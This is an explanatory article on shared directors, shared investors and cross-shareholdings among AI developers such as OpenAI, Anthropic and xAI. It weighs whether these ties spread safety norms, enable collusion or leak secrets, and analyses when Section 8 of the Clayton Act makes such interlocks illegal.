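# Shared directors and shared investors among AI developers: safety norms, collusion and leaks

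## What are board interlocks and cross-investments?

Competing companies sometimes share directors or investors. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is a director of Databricks, and Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, is a director of Fivetran. Both companies help businesses collect and organize large amounts of data. In August 2026 the US Justice Department was investigating the arrangement, according to *Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors* (Sisco and Mascarenhas, 2026).

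A board interlock exists when one person serves as a director or senior officer of two companies at the same time. Economists use a broader term, common leadership, for two firms that share any director or senior executive. In a newer and less well-known arrangement, which lawyers call an investor-level interlock, two people from the same investment firm sit on the boards of two rival companies. Ownership can also connect rivals when nobody sits on both boards. Common ownership means that the same investor holds shares in two or more competing companies, and cross-investment means that one company holds a stake in a competitor, supplier or customer. AI developers have ties of several of these kinds, which might spread good safety practices between them, help them collude, or leak their secrets to one another.

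### What a director does and sees

Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the board has ultimate responsibility for a company's business but rarely runs it. Directors appoint the senior officers, approve the long-term strategy and financial goals, and monitor the results (Laster and Zeberkiewicz, 2014, *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors*). A board can also remove the person who runs an AI developer, though people with no seat on the board can sometimes force it to back down. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

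The board acts as a group. Every director has a right to be heard, and none may send a proxy. The directors can decide something without meeting only if all of them sign, so they cannot use this procedure to bypass a director who might object. A Delaware court has applied the rule even to directors with a conflict of interest.

A board seat is useful to a competitor mostly because of the information directors receive. Florence Thépot, a competition lawyer at the University of Strasbourg who wrote the opening article of CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Interlocking* (2023), says this includes strategic, accounting and commercial information, as well as the hiring and pay of executives. At an AI developer, it would plausibly include computing budgets, unannounced prices and safety test results. Directors can also ask for more. JD Supra's *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services Inc* describes their access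 to company records as "essentially unfettered", and says a 2016 ruling was almost unprecedented in limiting that access for a director who meant to compete with or harm the company. The National Law Review gives three exceptions to directors' access: an agreement that limits it, legal advice to a committee that excludes the director, and a dispute so adversarial that the director could not reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyer. Holding a seat at a rival is not itself an exception, although a company could write an agreement to cover it.

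In exchange for this access, directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty. Care means preparing properly and paying attention. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own and of anyone else's, and it includes confidentiality, so a director may not use what the board discusses for some other business. Laster and Zeberkiewicz stress that directors owe this duty to the company and all its shareholders, even when a single investor picked them. Nominees do sometimes side against the investor that nominated them. When Air Products was trying to take over Airgas, it got three of its nominees elected to the Airgas board. They studied the numbers, hired outside advisers, and then agreed with the existing directors that the offer was too low. People have also gone to court over how far directors must keep information from the shareholder that chose them. In *Kortum v. Webasto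 Sunroofs Inc*, one issue was whether a judge could forbid a director to show company records to the shareholder that had chosen that director and owned half the stock.

A director who serves two rivals owes these duties to both. Suppose a director of two AI developers learns at one board meeting that the first developer will halve its prices in March, and a week later the second board meets to set its own prices. Telling the second board would betray the first, but keeping quiet would leave the second board to set prices without information that one of its own members has. For this reason, Yaron Nili, a law professor writing in the same issue as Thépot, doubts that one person can always satisfy both sets of duties. *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Gerut and Garfinkle, 2026) quotes an email in which Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School wrote that directors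 with duties to both companies will not want to encourage either one to hurt the other. Competition could weaken this way even if nobody shares secrets or agrees to collude.

When a director has a conflict of interest, the director discloses it and the board decides what to do about it, Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School told Fortune (2023). Often the director leaves the room for that item. This works well enough for a single contract but badly for two companies that compete across most of what they sell. The director would have to sit out much of the agenda, and leaving the room does not address what the director already knows.

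Congress banned interlocks between competing corporations in 1914, in Section 8 of the Clayton Act. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025) recount in *Anticompetitive Directors* that the ban followed two investigations that had found directors linking banks, manufacturers and railroads, which let nominal rivals share information and avoid competing without an open cartel. According to Thépot, all three political parties had called for such a law in 1912. The Spectator (1914) reported that a ban was President Woodrow Wilson's first recommendation in a message to Congress on trusts and monopolies in January 1914.

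### How the links differ

The table sorts the links by how much influence they give and how much information they reveal. An observer (fourth row) attends board meetings and receives the board papers but has no vote. Information rights are contract terms that entitle an investor or partner to a company's internal financial or technical information.

| Link | Example | Influence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
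| Same person on two boards (board interlock) | Reid Hoffman at Microsoft and OpenAI, 2017–2023 | A vote and a voice at both companies | Both sets of board papers |
| Executive of one company on the other's board (board interlock) | Eric Schmidt of Google at Apple, until 2009 | Management of one company, a vote at the other | One set of board papers, plus daily knowledge of the other business |
| Two partners of one investor on rival boards (investor-level interlock) | Alfred Lin at DoorDash and Ravi Gupta at Instacart, both of Sequoia Capital | One vote at each company, with a shared employer | One set of papers each; the firm could see both unless the partners keep them apart |
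| Board observer | Deannah Templeton of Microsoft at OpenAI, 2023–2024 | No vote, though often a chance to speak | Usually what the directors get |
| Investor with shares in both, no seat (common ownership) | BlackRock and Vanguard, in most listed companies | Votes in board elections, conversations with managers | Public reports, plus any information rights |
| Company with a stake in its rival (cross-investment) | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | Whatever the contract grants, from nothing to a veto | Whatever the contract grants |

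The entries for Hoffman and Templeton are allegations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) summarizes these allegations without taking a position on the facts.

An executive on a rival's board is probably the most direct of these channels, since the same person reads one company's plans and gives orders at the other. The problem can also arise without a new appointment, as it did for Schmidt, whose two roles came into conflict when Google and Apple began to compete in smartphones, according to Fortune. It can also involve companies that are only partly rivals. Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026) points out that Databricks and Fivetran compete in some areas and are partners in others. AI developers add products quickly, so a harmless pair of board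 seats could create a conflict within a year or two.

Miles and colleagues argue that having two partners of one investor sit on the boards of rival companies may be just as bad as having one person sit on both. Each partner has a duty to the investment firm as well as to the company. When the firm has one seat in an industry, those duties mostly align, because everyone wants that company to make money. When it has seats at two competitors, the firm does best if neither hurts the other, and its senior people usually take a share of its profits. The two partners may also work in the same office every day. These facts suggest motive and opportunity, but Miles and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show investors telling partners to hold a company back, or partners doing it.

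Board observers have less formal power than directors but receive nearly as much written material. Any duty they have to keep it confidential usually comes from a contract, which may be less strict than a director's duty of loyalty.

The links in the last two rows work mainly through financial incentives. A company that owns a fifth of its rival loses $20 on that stake for every $100 of profit it takes from the rival, so it has slightly less reason to compete for that profit. A fund that owns shares in both companies has a similar interest in seeing neither hurt the other, but it doesn't set prices or choose products, and economists dispute how its interest would influence the managers who do. In practice the categories overlap. Of the investor-level interlocks that Miles and colleagues found, 56.8 percent involved an investment firm with money in both companies.

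These ties are common. Miles and colleagues searched a commercial database of 75,028 companies with an office in North America and found 1,777 board interlocks and 4,632 investor-level interlocks between direct competitors. Among companies with at least five known directors, 13.4 percent had an interlock of either kind; in information technology the figure was 16.9 percent. The counts are rough. The database includes some advisers and observers among the directors, and two companies counted as competitors if either appeared on the other's list of competitors, both of which can inflate the counts. Missing board members lower them, which is why Miles and colleagues treat their totals as a minimum.

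Much of this follows from how venture capital works. Nili told Gerut and Garfinkle that firms back several similar startups, put more money into the ones that make progress, and often take a board seat as part of the investment. In 65.7 percent of the board interlocks for which Miles and colleagues had full dates, the fund had invested before its employee joined the board, or on the same day. Presumably few of those investors set out to connect two rivals, even though they did.

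### What the links might do

The hopeful hypothesis is that these ties spread safety practices. Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A director who has seen one developer apply its framework can tell another developer's board what worked. If this happens, the second developer should adopt similar practices soon after the shared director joins, and sooner than developers without such a tie. The two developers' practices should also share details that laws and public documents don't explain. Similar practices alone are weak evidence that the tie spread them, since an investor who cares about safety may have chosen two companies that were already careful.

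Thépot describes two ways collusion could come about. Shared information can help rivals reach an agreement and catch whoever breaks it. Even without an agreement, people who meet regularly in boardrooms could become reluctant to back aggressive moves against each other. Either way, both companies would probably have higher profits, along with higher prices or fewer new products. They might also gradually move into separate markets where they seldom compete directly. Fewer employees would move between them, as happens under a no-poach agreement, in which employers promise not to recruit each other's staff. Most of these effects should fade once the link between the companies ends.

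A leak looks different from collusion because one company can gain at the other's expense by learning what the other meant to keep secret. Their research and products should then grow more alike, whereas companies dividing up a market would make theirs more distinct. The company that keeps losing its ideas should also spend less on developing new ones. These effects should outlast the link between the companies. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that information gained through an interlock can keep hindering competition after the director resigns, for as long as the information stays sensitive.

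A single remark by a shared director could spread a safety norm, make collusion easier and leak confidential information. Suppose a director of two developers tells the second board that the first has found signs that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and will hold the model back for two months while staff add safeguards. The second board has now heard of a precaution it could copy. It also knows it won't have to compete with the new model for two months, so it can keep prices up or delay its own release. And it has learned the first developer's schedule and a hint of what the model can do, neither of which had been announced. If both companies then delay, someone who sees only the delay cannot tell whether they are being cautious or colluding. It would help to know whether the second developer added safeguards of its own in those two months, what happened to prices,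 and whether the first board had agreed to let the director speak.

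## Which AI developers share directors or investors?

Links between competitors are common enough that it would be odd if AI developers had none. Miles and colleagues counted 1,777 board interlocks involving 2,309 companies, or 3.1 percent of those in their database. (Their introduction gives 2,309 as the number of interlocks, but their results table gives it as the number of companies.) They also counted 4,632 investor-level interlocks involving 2,927 companies. In total, 4,018 companies had at least one kind of link, so roughly 1,200 must have had both. If each interlock joins two companies, those with investor-level interlocks had about three each on average, which fits the way venture capital firms invest.

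Counting these links requires deciding which companies compete, and earlier researchers had to do this crudely. Nili found 2,180 overlaps in 2016 among the 1,500 large listed American companies in a stock index, but he relied on government industry codes, which treat a company that makes only sinks as a competitor of one that makes only toilets. Miles and colleagues instead used lists of competitors from the database company PitchBook. PitchBook told them that its staff research and tag competitors by hand, and that it also uses lists from another company and search data, such as the names a search engine suggests after someone types "Uber vs." It also has software that finds similar companies, but relies on it less.

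Investors pay for PitchBook's data, which is some evidence that it is useful, but nobody outside PitchBook can check the lists. The lists may also be imprecise in the cases that matter for AI. For example, people might well search for a comparison between a developer's chatbot and a product that another company built on that developer's model, but those two companies are supplier and customer as well as partial rivals.

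The count is a minimum because many directors are missing from the data. PitchBook had an average of 3.5 directors per company, whereas listed American companies average 10.8, and even the small ones average 7.9. The share of companies with a link rises as the data get better, from 5.4 percent of all companies to 9.1 percent of those with at least three known directors and 13.4 percent of those with at least five. Miles and colleagues take this as a sign of how much they missed, which is probably partly right. But companies with well-documented boards are also likely to be bigger and to have more outside investors, so they may really have more links. Even among companies with at least five known directors, 14.6 percent of those with revenue of $5 million or more had a link, against 11.4 percent of those with less. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 13.4 percent figure to all 75,028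 companies.

The count also includes people who sit on the boards of both a parent company and its subsidiary, which the law allows when the parent owns the whole subsidiary. They inflate the count only slightly, since the share fell from 13.4 percent to 12.9 percent when Miles and colleagues excluded every majority-owned subsidiary.

The differences between industries are larger. Among companies with at least five known directors, 20.5 percent of those in healthcare and 16.9 percent of those in information technology had a link, compared with 7.9 percent elsewhere. The figure for drugs and biotechnology was 30.1 percent. Venture capital probably explains much of the difference. In 797 of the 1,777 board interlocks, the shared director worked for an investor in at least one of the two companies, and in 640 for an investor in both. Such links also seem to be getting more common, at least in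 biotechnology. An earlier study that Lemley coauthored found shared directors at 107 high-revenue biotechnology companies in 2011 and at 256 in 2020.

The information technology figure covers 5,985 companies, very few of which train large AI models. It shows that these links are common among software companies, but it isn't an estimate for the leading AI developers. Those have to be examined individually, and they share few directors but many shareholders.

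### Who sits on the boards

Nobody sits on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Reid Hoffman's time as a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI ended in 2023.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a commercial company, OpenAI Group, and many of the same people are directors of both. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). David Vélez, who founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the American bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Dina interprets the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027. Neither bank competes with OpenAI. Taylor's outside interests are closer to OpenAI's business, since he co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service.

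The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the commercial company but has the right to appoint and remove all its directors, as Stokel-Walker explains. This right is part of an agreement with California's attorney general. No outside shareholder can therefore put a director on OpenAI's board, however much it has invested.

Serving on both of OpenAI's boards can also divide a director's loyalties, even though it doesn't connect OpenAI to a rival. The Foundation's directors are supposed to restrain the company when its commercial plans conflict with its mission. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also serve the company, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." For this reason, OpenAI has kept a couple of people off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that can halt the release of a model, sits only on the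 Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board as an observer.

Christiano has also helped oversee Anthropic. He was one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. He stepped down in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to Anthropic's page about the trust. More than two years passed between the two roles, so this was never an interlock. Whatever he knew of Anthropic's plans was probably out of date by the time he reached OpenAI, though what he learned about overseeing an AI developer would have stayed relevant for longer.

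Anthropic's board has seven seats. Six weeks before the company's shares began trading in November 2026, a pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who filled them:

- Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.
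- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.
- The trust's fourth seat was empty. Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, had resigned from it in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, though loops doesn't say what the conflict was.

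The vacancy mattered because the trust had chosen only three directors, half of the board rather than a majority, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

Going public changed who elects Anthropic's directors. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that those votes fill three of the seven board seats and that the trust fills the other four. The founders can therefore choose three directors even if every other shareholder objects. Outside investors no longer elect a director of their own, as they did when preferred shareholders elected Razavi.

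The trust is a possible route for influence that a list of directors would miss, because a trustee with ties to a rival could help choose the majority of Anthropic's board without joining it. Going by the list in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), the trustees' main jobs are outside the AI industry. Besides Stubbs, they are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. One of the five places was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left the trust in August to become an executive at Anthropic.

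The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. They are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, but their independence in practice is harder to judge because the founders helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave. Employees other than the founders have their own class of shares for this sort of purpose, with votes on only a few matters, and none of these arrangements gives a competitor a say in the company.

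### Who owns the shares

Competitors own large stakes in Anthropic. After the public offering, Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4 percent, according to figures Zinner takes from the final prospectus. Both stakes would be slightly lower if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares, which these figures exclude. In June, before those figures were available, Fortune (2026) had only a rough estimate of Amazon's stake, in the mid-to-high teens, and used court documents that put Google's at about 14 percent.

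A contract caps Google's ownership of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that if a purchase would take Google over the cap, it receives fewer shares and the rest of its money goes into a note, which is a form of debt. The cap therefore doesn't limit how much money Google can put into Anthropic.

On the day the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies had bought about $26 billion of its shares in a separate private sale. They were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Google spent about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, leaving roughly $12.5 billion for the other four. Anthropic had already arranged some of the $26 billion. For example, Google's purchase halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from Google under an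 earlier agreement.

All the shares in the private sale, as well as Amazon's, are Class N shares. These earn the same profits as ordinary shares but carry no vote on general matters, so Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic but have no say in who its directors are. If the owner sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary shares, and the buyer gets the votes.

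They have other ways to influence it, though. Anthropic's filing says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Suppliers' contracts also set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay for it, and now owns part of Anthropic. Zinner points out that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, if Google or Amazon wanted to influence Anthropic, their cloud contracts look like a more promising tool than their shares.

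Microsoft's largest stake is in OpenAI. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with 27 percent of the company, worth around $135 billion, and access to its technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has raised more money since, so the percentage is probably lower now. Microsoft also bought a stake in Anthropic in November 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon and Nvidia, which also invest in Anthropic, would invest in OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also develop their own AI models.

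Google has an indirect stake in another rival, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, largely by accident. Google bought shares in the rocket company SpaceX in 2015, when SpaceX had almost no AI business, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026.

Financial investors spread their money similarly, though the sizes of their stakes are usually private. When xAI announced a funding round in December 2024, it named Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners among the investors, along with Nvidia and AMD. Sequoia had already invested in OpenAI. Lightspeed led a funding round at Anthropic in March 2025, and that September it invested in the French developer Mistral, again with Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia. So Lightspeed has backed three direct competitors. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, was a director of Meta when his firm invested in two of Meta's competitors,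 xAI and Mistral.

The table shows board seats alongside shareholdings. The right-hand column includes only shareholders that compete with the developer or have invested in one of its rivals.

| Developer | Directors with posts elsewhere | Shareholders with ties to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bret Taylor (co-founder of Sierra), David Vélez (Nubank), Robin Vince (BNY) | Microsoft (27% in October 2025), Amazon, Nvidia, Sequoia |
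| Anthropic | Before the listing: Yasmin Razavi (Spark Capital), Vas Narasimhan (Novartis) | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Lightspeed |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk (Tesla) | Google, Nvidia, AMD, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Lightspeed |
| Mistral | No link to a rival's board known | Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed |
| Meta | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), as of 2025 | BlackRock, Vanguard |
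| Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet | None at OpenAI or Anthropic | BlackRock, Vanguard |
| Microsoft | None at OpenAI since 2023 | BlackRock, Vanguard |
| Amazon | None at OpenAI or Anthropic | BlackRock, Vanguard |
| Nvidia | None at OpenAI or Anthropic | BlackRock, Vanguard |

BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in all five technology giants through their funds. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and these funds will presumably end up owning a good deal of it too. They won't have much say there, because ordinary shares, including all those the public bought, together carry 49.9 percent of the general vote. A fund that wanted Anthropic to compete less aggressively with Google could never outvote the founders, so it would have to persuade them.

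## When is a shared director illegal?

Section 8 of the Clayton Act applies to people who sit on boards or hold senior offices, so Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic don't violate it on their own. *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024), the section's text in the U.S. Code, forbids anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if both are above a certain size and compete for more than a small part of their sales. Each of these conditions excludes some links that look just as worrying.

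An "officer" is someone the board elects or chooses. A chief executive nearly always qualifies, but a head of research hired by the chief executive may not, even though that person probably knows more about the next model than any director does. *An Analysis of the “Deputization” Theory of Section 8*, a critique by the law firm Foley & Lardner of how the government reads the ban, gives the example of a pricing analyst who works part-time for two competitors. The analyst could do as much harm as a shared director, but Section 8 doesn't apply to the analyst. In 2025 the government argued that Section 8 also covers board observers.

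Section 8 of the Clayton Act applies only if each corporation has more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, which is roughly its net worth. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, adjusts this threshold every year in line with gross national product. Its *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) increased the threshold from $51.38 million in 2025, effective January 16, 2026. A company that can pay to train a large model has usually raised many times the current threshold.

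Two corporations are competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law. One overlapping product line can be enough, according to another law firm's guide, BCLP's *Don’t Forget About Clayton Act Thresholds For Your Directors and Officers* (2025).

Courts disagree about how to tell whether two products compete. Some use the test from merger cases, which is roughly whether enough customers would switch from one product to the other if prices changed. In a 1981 case about the manufacturer TRW, the federal appeals court that covers California called this test too restrictive for Section 8. It also considered whether the industry and its customers see the products as rivals, whether the companies make them in similar ways, and whether each product has distinctive customers. Suppose one AI developer sells a chatbot to consumers and another sells a coding assistant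 to businesses. That court would probably say that they compete, because they train similar models in similar ways and the industry generally sees them as rivals, even though they have different customers.

A company's own statements about its competitors can matter too. Michelle Hale and Jake Philipoom say in CPI Antitrust Chronicle that the Justice Department has searched the risk warnings in companies' securities filings for possible interlocks. It was apparently looking for cases where one company named the other as a competitor. Anthropic's filing names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors. Hale and Philipoom argue that a company on such a list isn't necessarily a competitor under Section 8. That seems right, because the lists exist to warn investors, and naming too many companies is safer than naming too few.

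An interlock that meets all these conditions is per se illegal. Nobody has to show that prices rose or that secrets changed hands, and the companies can't defend the interlock by showing that it did good. A director who joined a second developer's board purely to improve its safety testing would violate Section 8 just as much as one who joined to fix prices. In a 1953 case about the retailer Sears, a federal court explained that Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for collusion before anyone used it.

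Two appeals courts have since expressed doubts, though in remarks that didn't decide the cases. One wrote in 2012 that courts would forbid an interlock only if they would also forbid the two companies to merge. Miles and colleagues object that this contradicts the text of Section 8, and that Congress rejected the same standard when it rewrote the section in 1990.

The usual remedy is for the director to resign from one of the boards. Private plaintiffs can ask for damages, but three lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, also writing in CPI Antitrust Chronicle, say that no court has ever awarded any. Miles and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to avoid an interlock, because the worst likely outcome is having to find another director, and they keep whatever they gained in the meantime. But a resignation doesn't always end the case. In 1977 an appeals court let the FTC keep considering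 an order against a company after the shared director had left.

Few disputes reach a judge because most directors resign rather than fight. The government filed fewer than 25 cases in the law's first fifty years. So courts have addressed several of the questions that matter most for AI companies in only one or two old decisions, some of which conflict.

### How small an overlap is exempt

Congress added three exemptions in 1990. They depend on competitive sales, meaning a company's revenue in its last financial year from products that compete with the other company's. An interlock is exempt if any one of these is true:

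- Either company has competitive sales below $5,440,200. (This is the 2026 figure. In 2025 it was $5.138 million.)
- Either company's competitive sales are below 2 percent of its own total sales.
- Each company's competitive sales are below 4 percent of its own total sales.

The table applies these rules to pairs of invented companies, each pair with one director in common.

| Pair | First company: competitive / total sales | Second company: competitive / total sales | Result |
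|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate and AI developer | $3 billion / $200 billion (1.5%) | $5 billion / $5 billion (100%) | Exempt, because the conglomerate is under 2% |
| Two AI developers | $5 billion / $5 billion (100%) | $1.8 billion / $2 billion (90%) | Illegal |
| Two conglomerates | $3 billion / $100 billion (3%) | $2.1 billion / $60 billion (3.5%) | Exempt, because both are under 4% |
| Two conglomerates, more overlap | $3 billion / $100 billion (3%) | $3 billion / $60 billion (5%) | Illegal |
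| AI developer and startup | $5 million / $5 billion (0.1%) | $5 million / $5 million (100%) | Exempt, because both are under $5,440,200 |

In the first row, the conglomerate sells $3 billion worth of AI a year, more than half as much as the specialized developer, and may well be one of the developer's most important rivals. The shared director is still legal because the conglomerate sells so much else. If the conglomerate spun off its AI business and the director moved to the new company, holding both positions would be illegal. Congress may have meant to exempt companies that barely compete, but a percentage of total sales is a poor measure of competition when one of the companies is enormous.

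For a real cloud company, the hard part would be deciding which sales compete. Suppose the conglomerate in the first row also takes in $4 billion by selling the developer's models through its online marketplace. The two companies may compete for these sales, since customers could have bought the models from the developer directly, or the conglomerate may only be the developer's distributor. If the $4 billion counts, competitive sales rise to 3.5 percent of the conglomerate's total. That is over the 2 percent limit, and the 4 percent rule would not exempt the director because all of the developer's sales compete. Whether the director could serve on both boards would then depend on how a court classified the marketplace. AI features in an office software subscription raise a similar problem, since someone would have to decide how much of the subscription price is for the AI.

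The exemptions also lag behind growth, which matters in an industry where a model can be out of date within months. Suppose the conglomerate's share of competitive sales is 1.5 percent in 2026 and 5 percent in 2027, and its financial year is the calendar year. The interlock stays exempt throughout 2027, because 2026 is the last completed year. Once the 2027 figures apply, a director who was eligible when elected has up to a year to leave, so the interlock could stay legal until almost the end of 2028. Directors who face re-election every year may get less time, because the grace period covers only those who were eligible when elected.

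### Can an investment firm be the "person"?

Section 8 clearly applies when one person sits on two boards, but it is much less clear whether it applies when an investment firm puts a different partner on each. Under a theory lawyers call deputization, it does, because the firm itself serves on both boards through the people it sends. The investigation of Databricks and Fivetran presumably depends on this theory, since Horowitz and Casado each sit on only one of the two boards.

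The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in a 2003 lawsuit between other parties, argues for deputization. The Clayton Act defines "person" to include corporations and associations. These can act only through human beings, but they must still obey other parts of the Act, such as its ban on paying certain commissions. If Section 8 didn't apply to them in the same way, an investor could get around it by sending two employees to sit on competitors' boards instead of one.

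Foley & Lardner replies that a corporation may be a person but can't "serve as a director", because Delaware law allows only human beings to be directors. It also cites John Nelson, a Wisconsin congressman who complained in 1914 that the bill would let investors keep control of competing companies through "dummy directors". Finally, it cites a House committee that reported in 1990 that Section 8 regulates only direct interlocks, in which the same person sits on both boards.

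Both pieces of history are weak evidence. Nelson thought the bill was too weak, so he had a reason to describe it as narrower than its supporters would have. The committee's remark is in a footnote that, according to the Justice Department, only repeats a treatise without explaining why. The treatise's later edition accepts that Section 8 can apply to two employees of the same investor. The argument about the word "serve" is stronger, but accepting it would also protect a firm that dictated every vote its employees cast, which is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose.

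Courts have mostly taken a middle position. In 1970 the Department of Justice sued the Cleveland Trust Company, alleging that the bank was, through its agents, a director of competing machine-tool makers. One senior bank officer sat on the board of one manufacturer, and another sat on the boards of two others. By the time the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio decided *United States v. Cleveland Trust Company* (1974), the second officer had retired and no longer had any formal tie to the bank. The court decided that warm feelings toward a former employer don't make someone its deputy, and that each case would depend on its own facts. Judge Battisti later entered an order, *Final Judgment*, to which the bank had consented. The Justice Department says the order adopts its theory. That may be so, but a settlement is weak evidence of how a judge would have ruled after a trial.

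In a second case, in 1991, the company Schneider tried to get its own people elected to the board of Square D, which competed with one of Schneider's subsidiaries. The court refused to dismiss Square D's claim under Section 8. It reasoned that if the ban covered only people with the title of director or officer, a company could evade it by sending someone with a different title. The court read the ban as also covering a company's other agents, but only those who had an employment or business relationship with the company. Schneider then bought Square D by agreement, so the court never made a final ruling.

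The clearest support for deputization, the idea that a firm can serve on a board through someone it places there, is from a trial court in New York. In *Reading International, Inc. v. Oaktree Capital Management LLC* (Lynch, 2003), the owner, operator and landlord of a Manhattan cinema sued Oaktree, an investment firm. Oaktree's president sat on the board of the cinema chain Loews, and another of its senior managers sat on the board of Loews's competitor Regal. The plaintiffs asked the court to imagine a director named Gepetto who gets a trusted associate, Pinocchio, onto a rival's board, listens to the meetings over a hidden radio and tells Pinocchio how to vote. The judge agreed that Gepetto would be serving on both boards. But to win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the two Oaktree directors acted as "puppets or instrumentalities of the corporation's will", not just that both worked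 for Oaktree. WilmerHale lawyers overlooked this decision when they wrote in 2023 that no court had ever addressed deputization.

Miles and colleagues think that a venture capital firm with a partner on the board of each of two AI developers would often fail the puppet test, because the partners would count as its puppets. They define control as the power to monitor, instruct and punish, and argue that an investment firm has all three powers over people who work for it full time. The firm also usually has a financial reason to use them, since it had invested in at least one of the two companies in 77.7 percent of the investor-level interlocks they found. Foley & Lardner considers it much harder to show that a director is a puppet, because the duty of loyalty requires directors to use independent judgment, and a director who does so is not a puppet.

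Foley & Lardner's reading seems closer to the wording of the 2003 decision. The court wanted proof that the directors were carrying out the firm's will, not just that the firm could give them orders. A plaintiff would need evidence of what happened inside the firm, such as whether the partners reported on board meetings to their colleagues, or whether anyone told them how to vote on a price cut or a release date. The test also fits venture capital awkwardly. If one of the two directors founded the firm, it is odd to say that the firm controls that person, though the founder might control the other director.

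The older cases also suggest a way around the ban. A firm could choose a retired partner for the second seat, as Foley & Lardner advises clients to consider. A retired partner would be much less likely to count as the firm's deputy, even if their friends and opinions hadn't changed.

A competitor with a friend among Anthropic's trustees probably wouldn't violate Section 8 either, because the directors whom the trustees elect would become the competitor's deputies only if they took its instructions.

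### Subsidiaries and suppliers

Some AI developers belong to larger companies, as Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Courts disagree about whether the subsidiary's business counts toward making a shared director illegal when a director of the parent company also sits on a rival developer's board.

In 1978, the appeals court that covers New York decided in *Kennecott Copper v. Curtiss-Wright* that Section 8 does not generally prohibit parent companies from sharing a director just because their subsidiaries compete. But in 1981, the appeals court that covers California said in *United States v. Crocker National Corporation* that the answer depends on how much control the parent has over the subsidiary's business. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1983 because Section 8 didn't apply to the banks in the case, which left the reasoning about subsidiaries with less authority. That reasoning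 has still attracted support, including from the New York trial court in the Square D case. Miles and colleagues think the 1978 decision was wrong.

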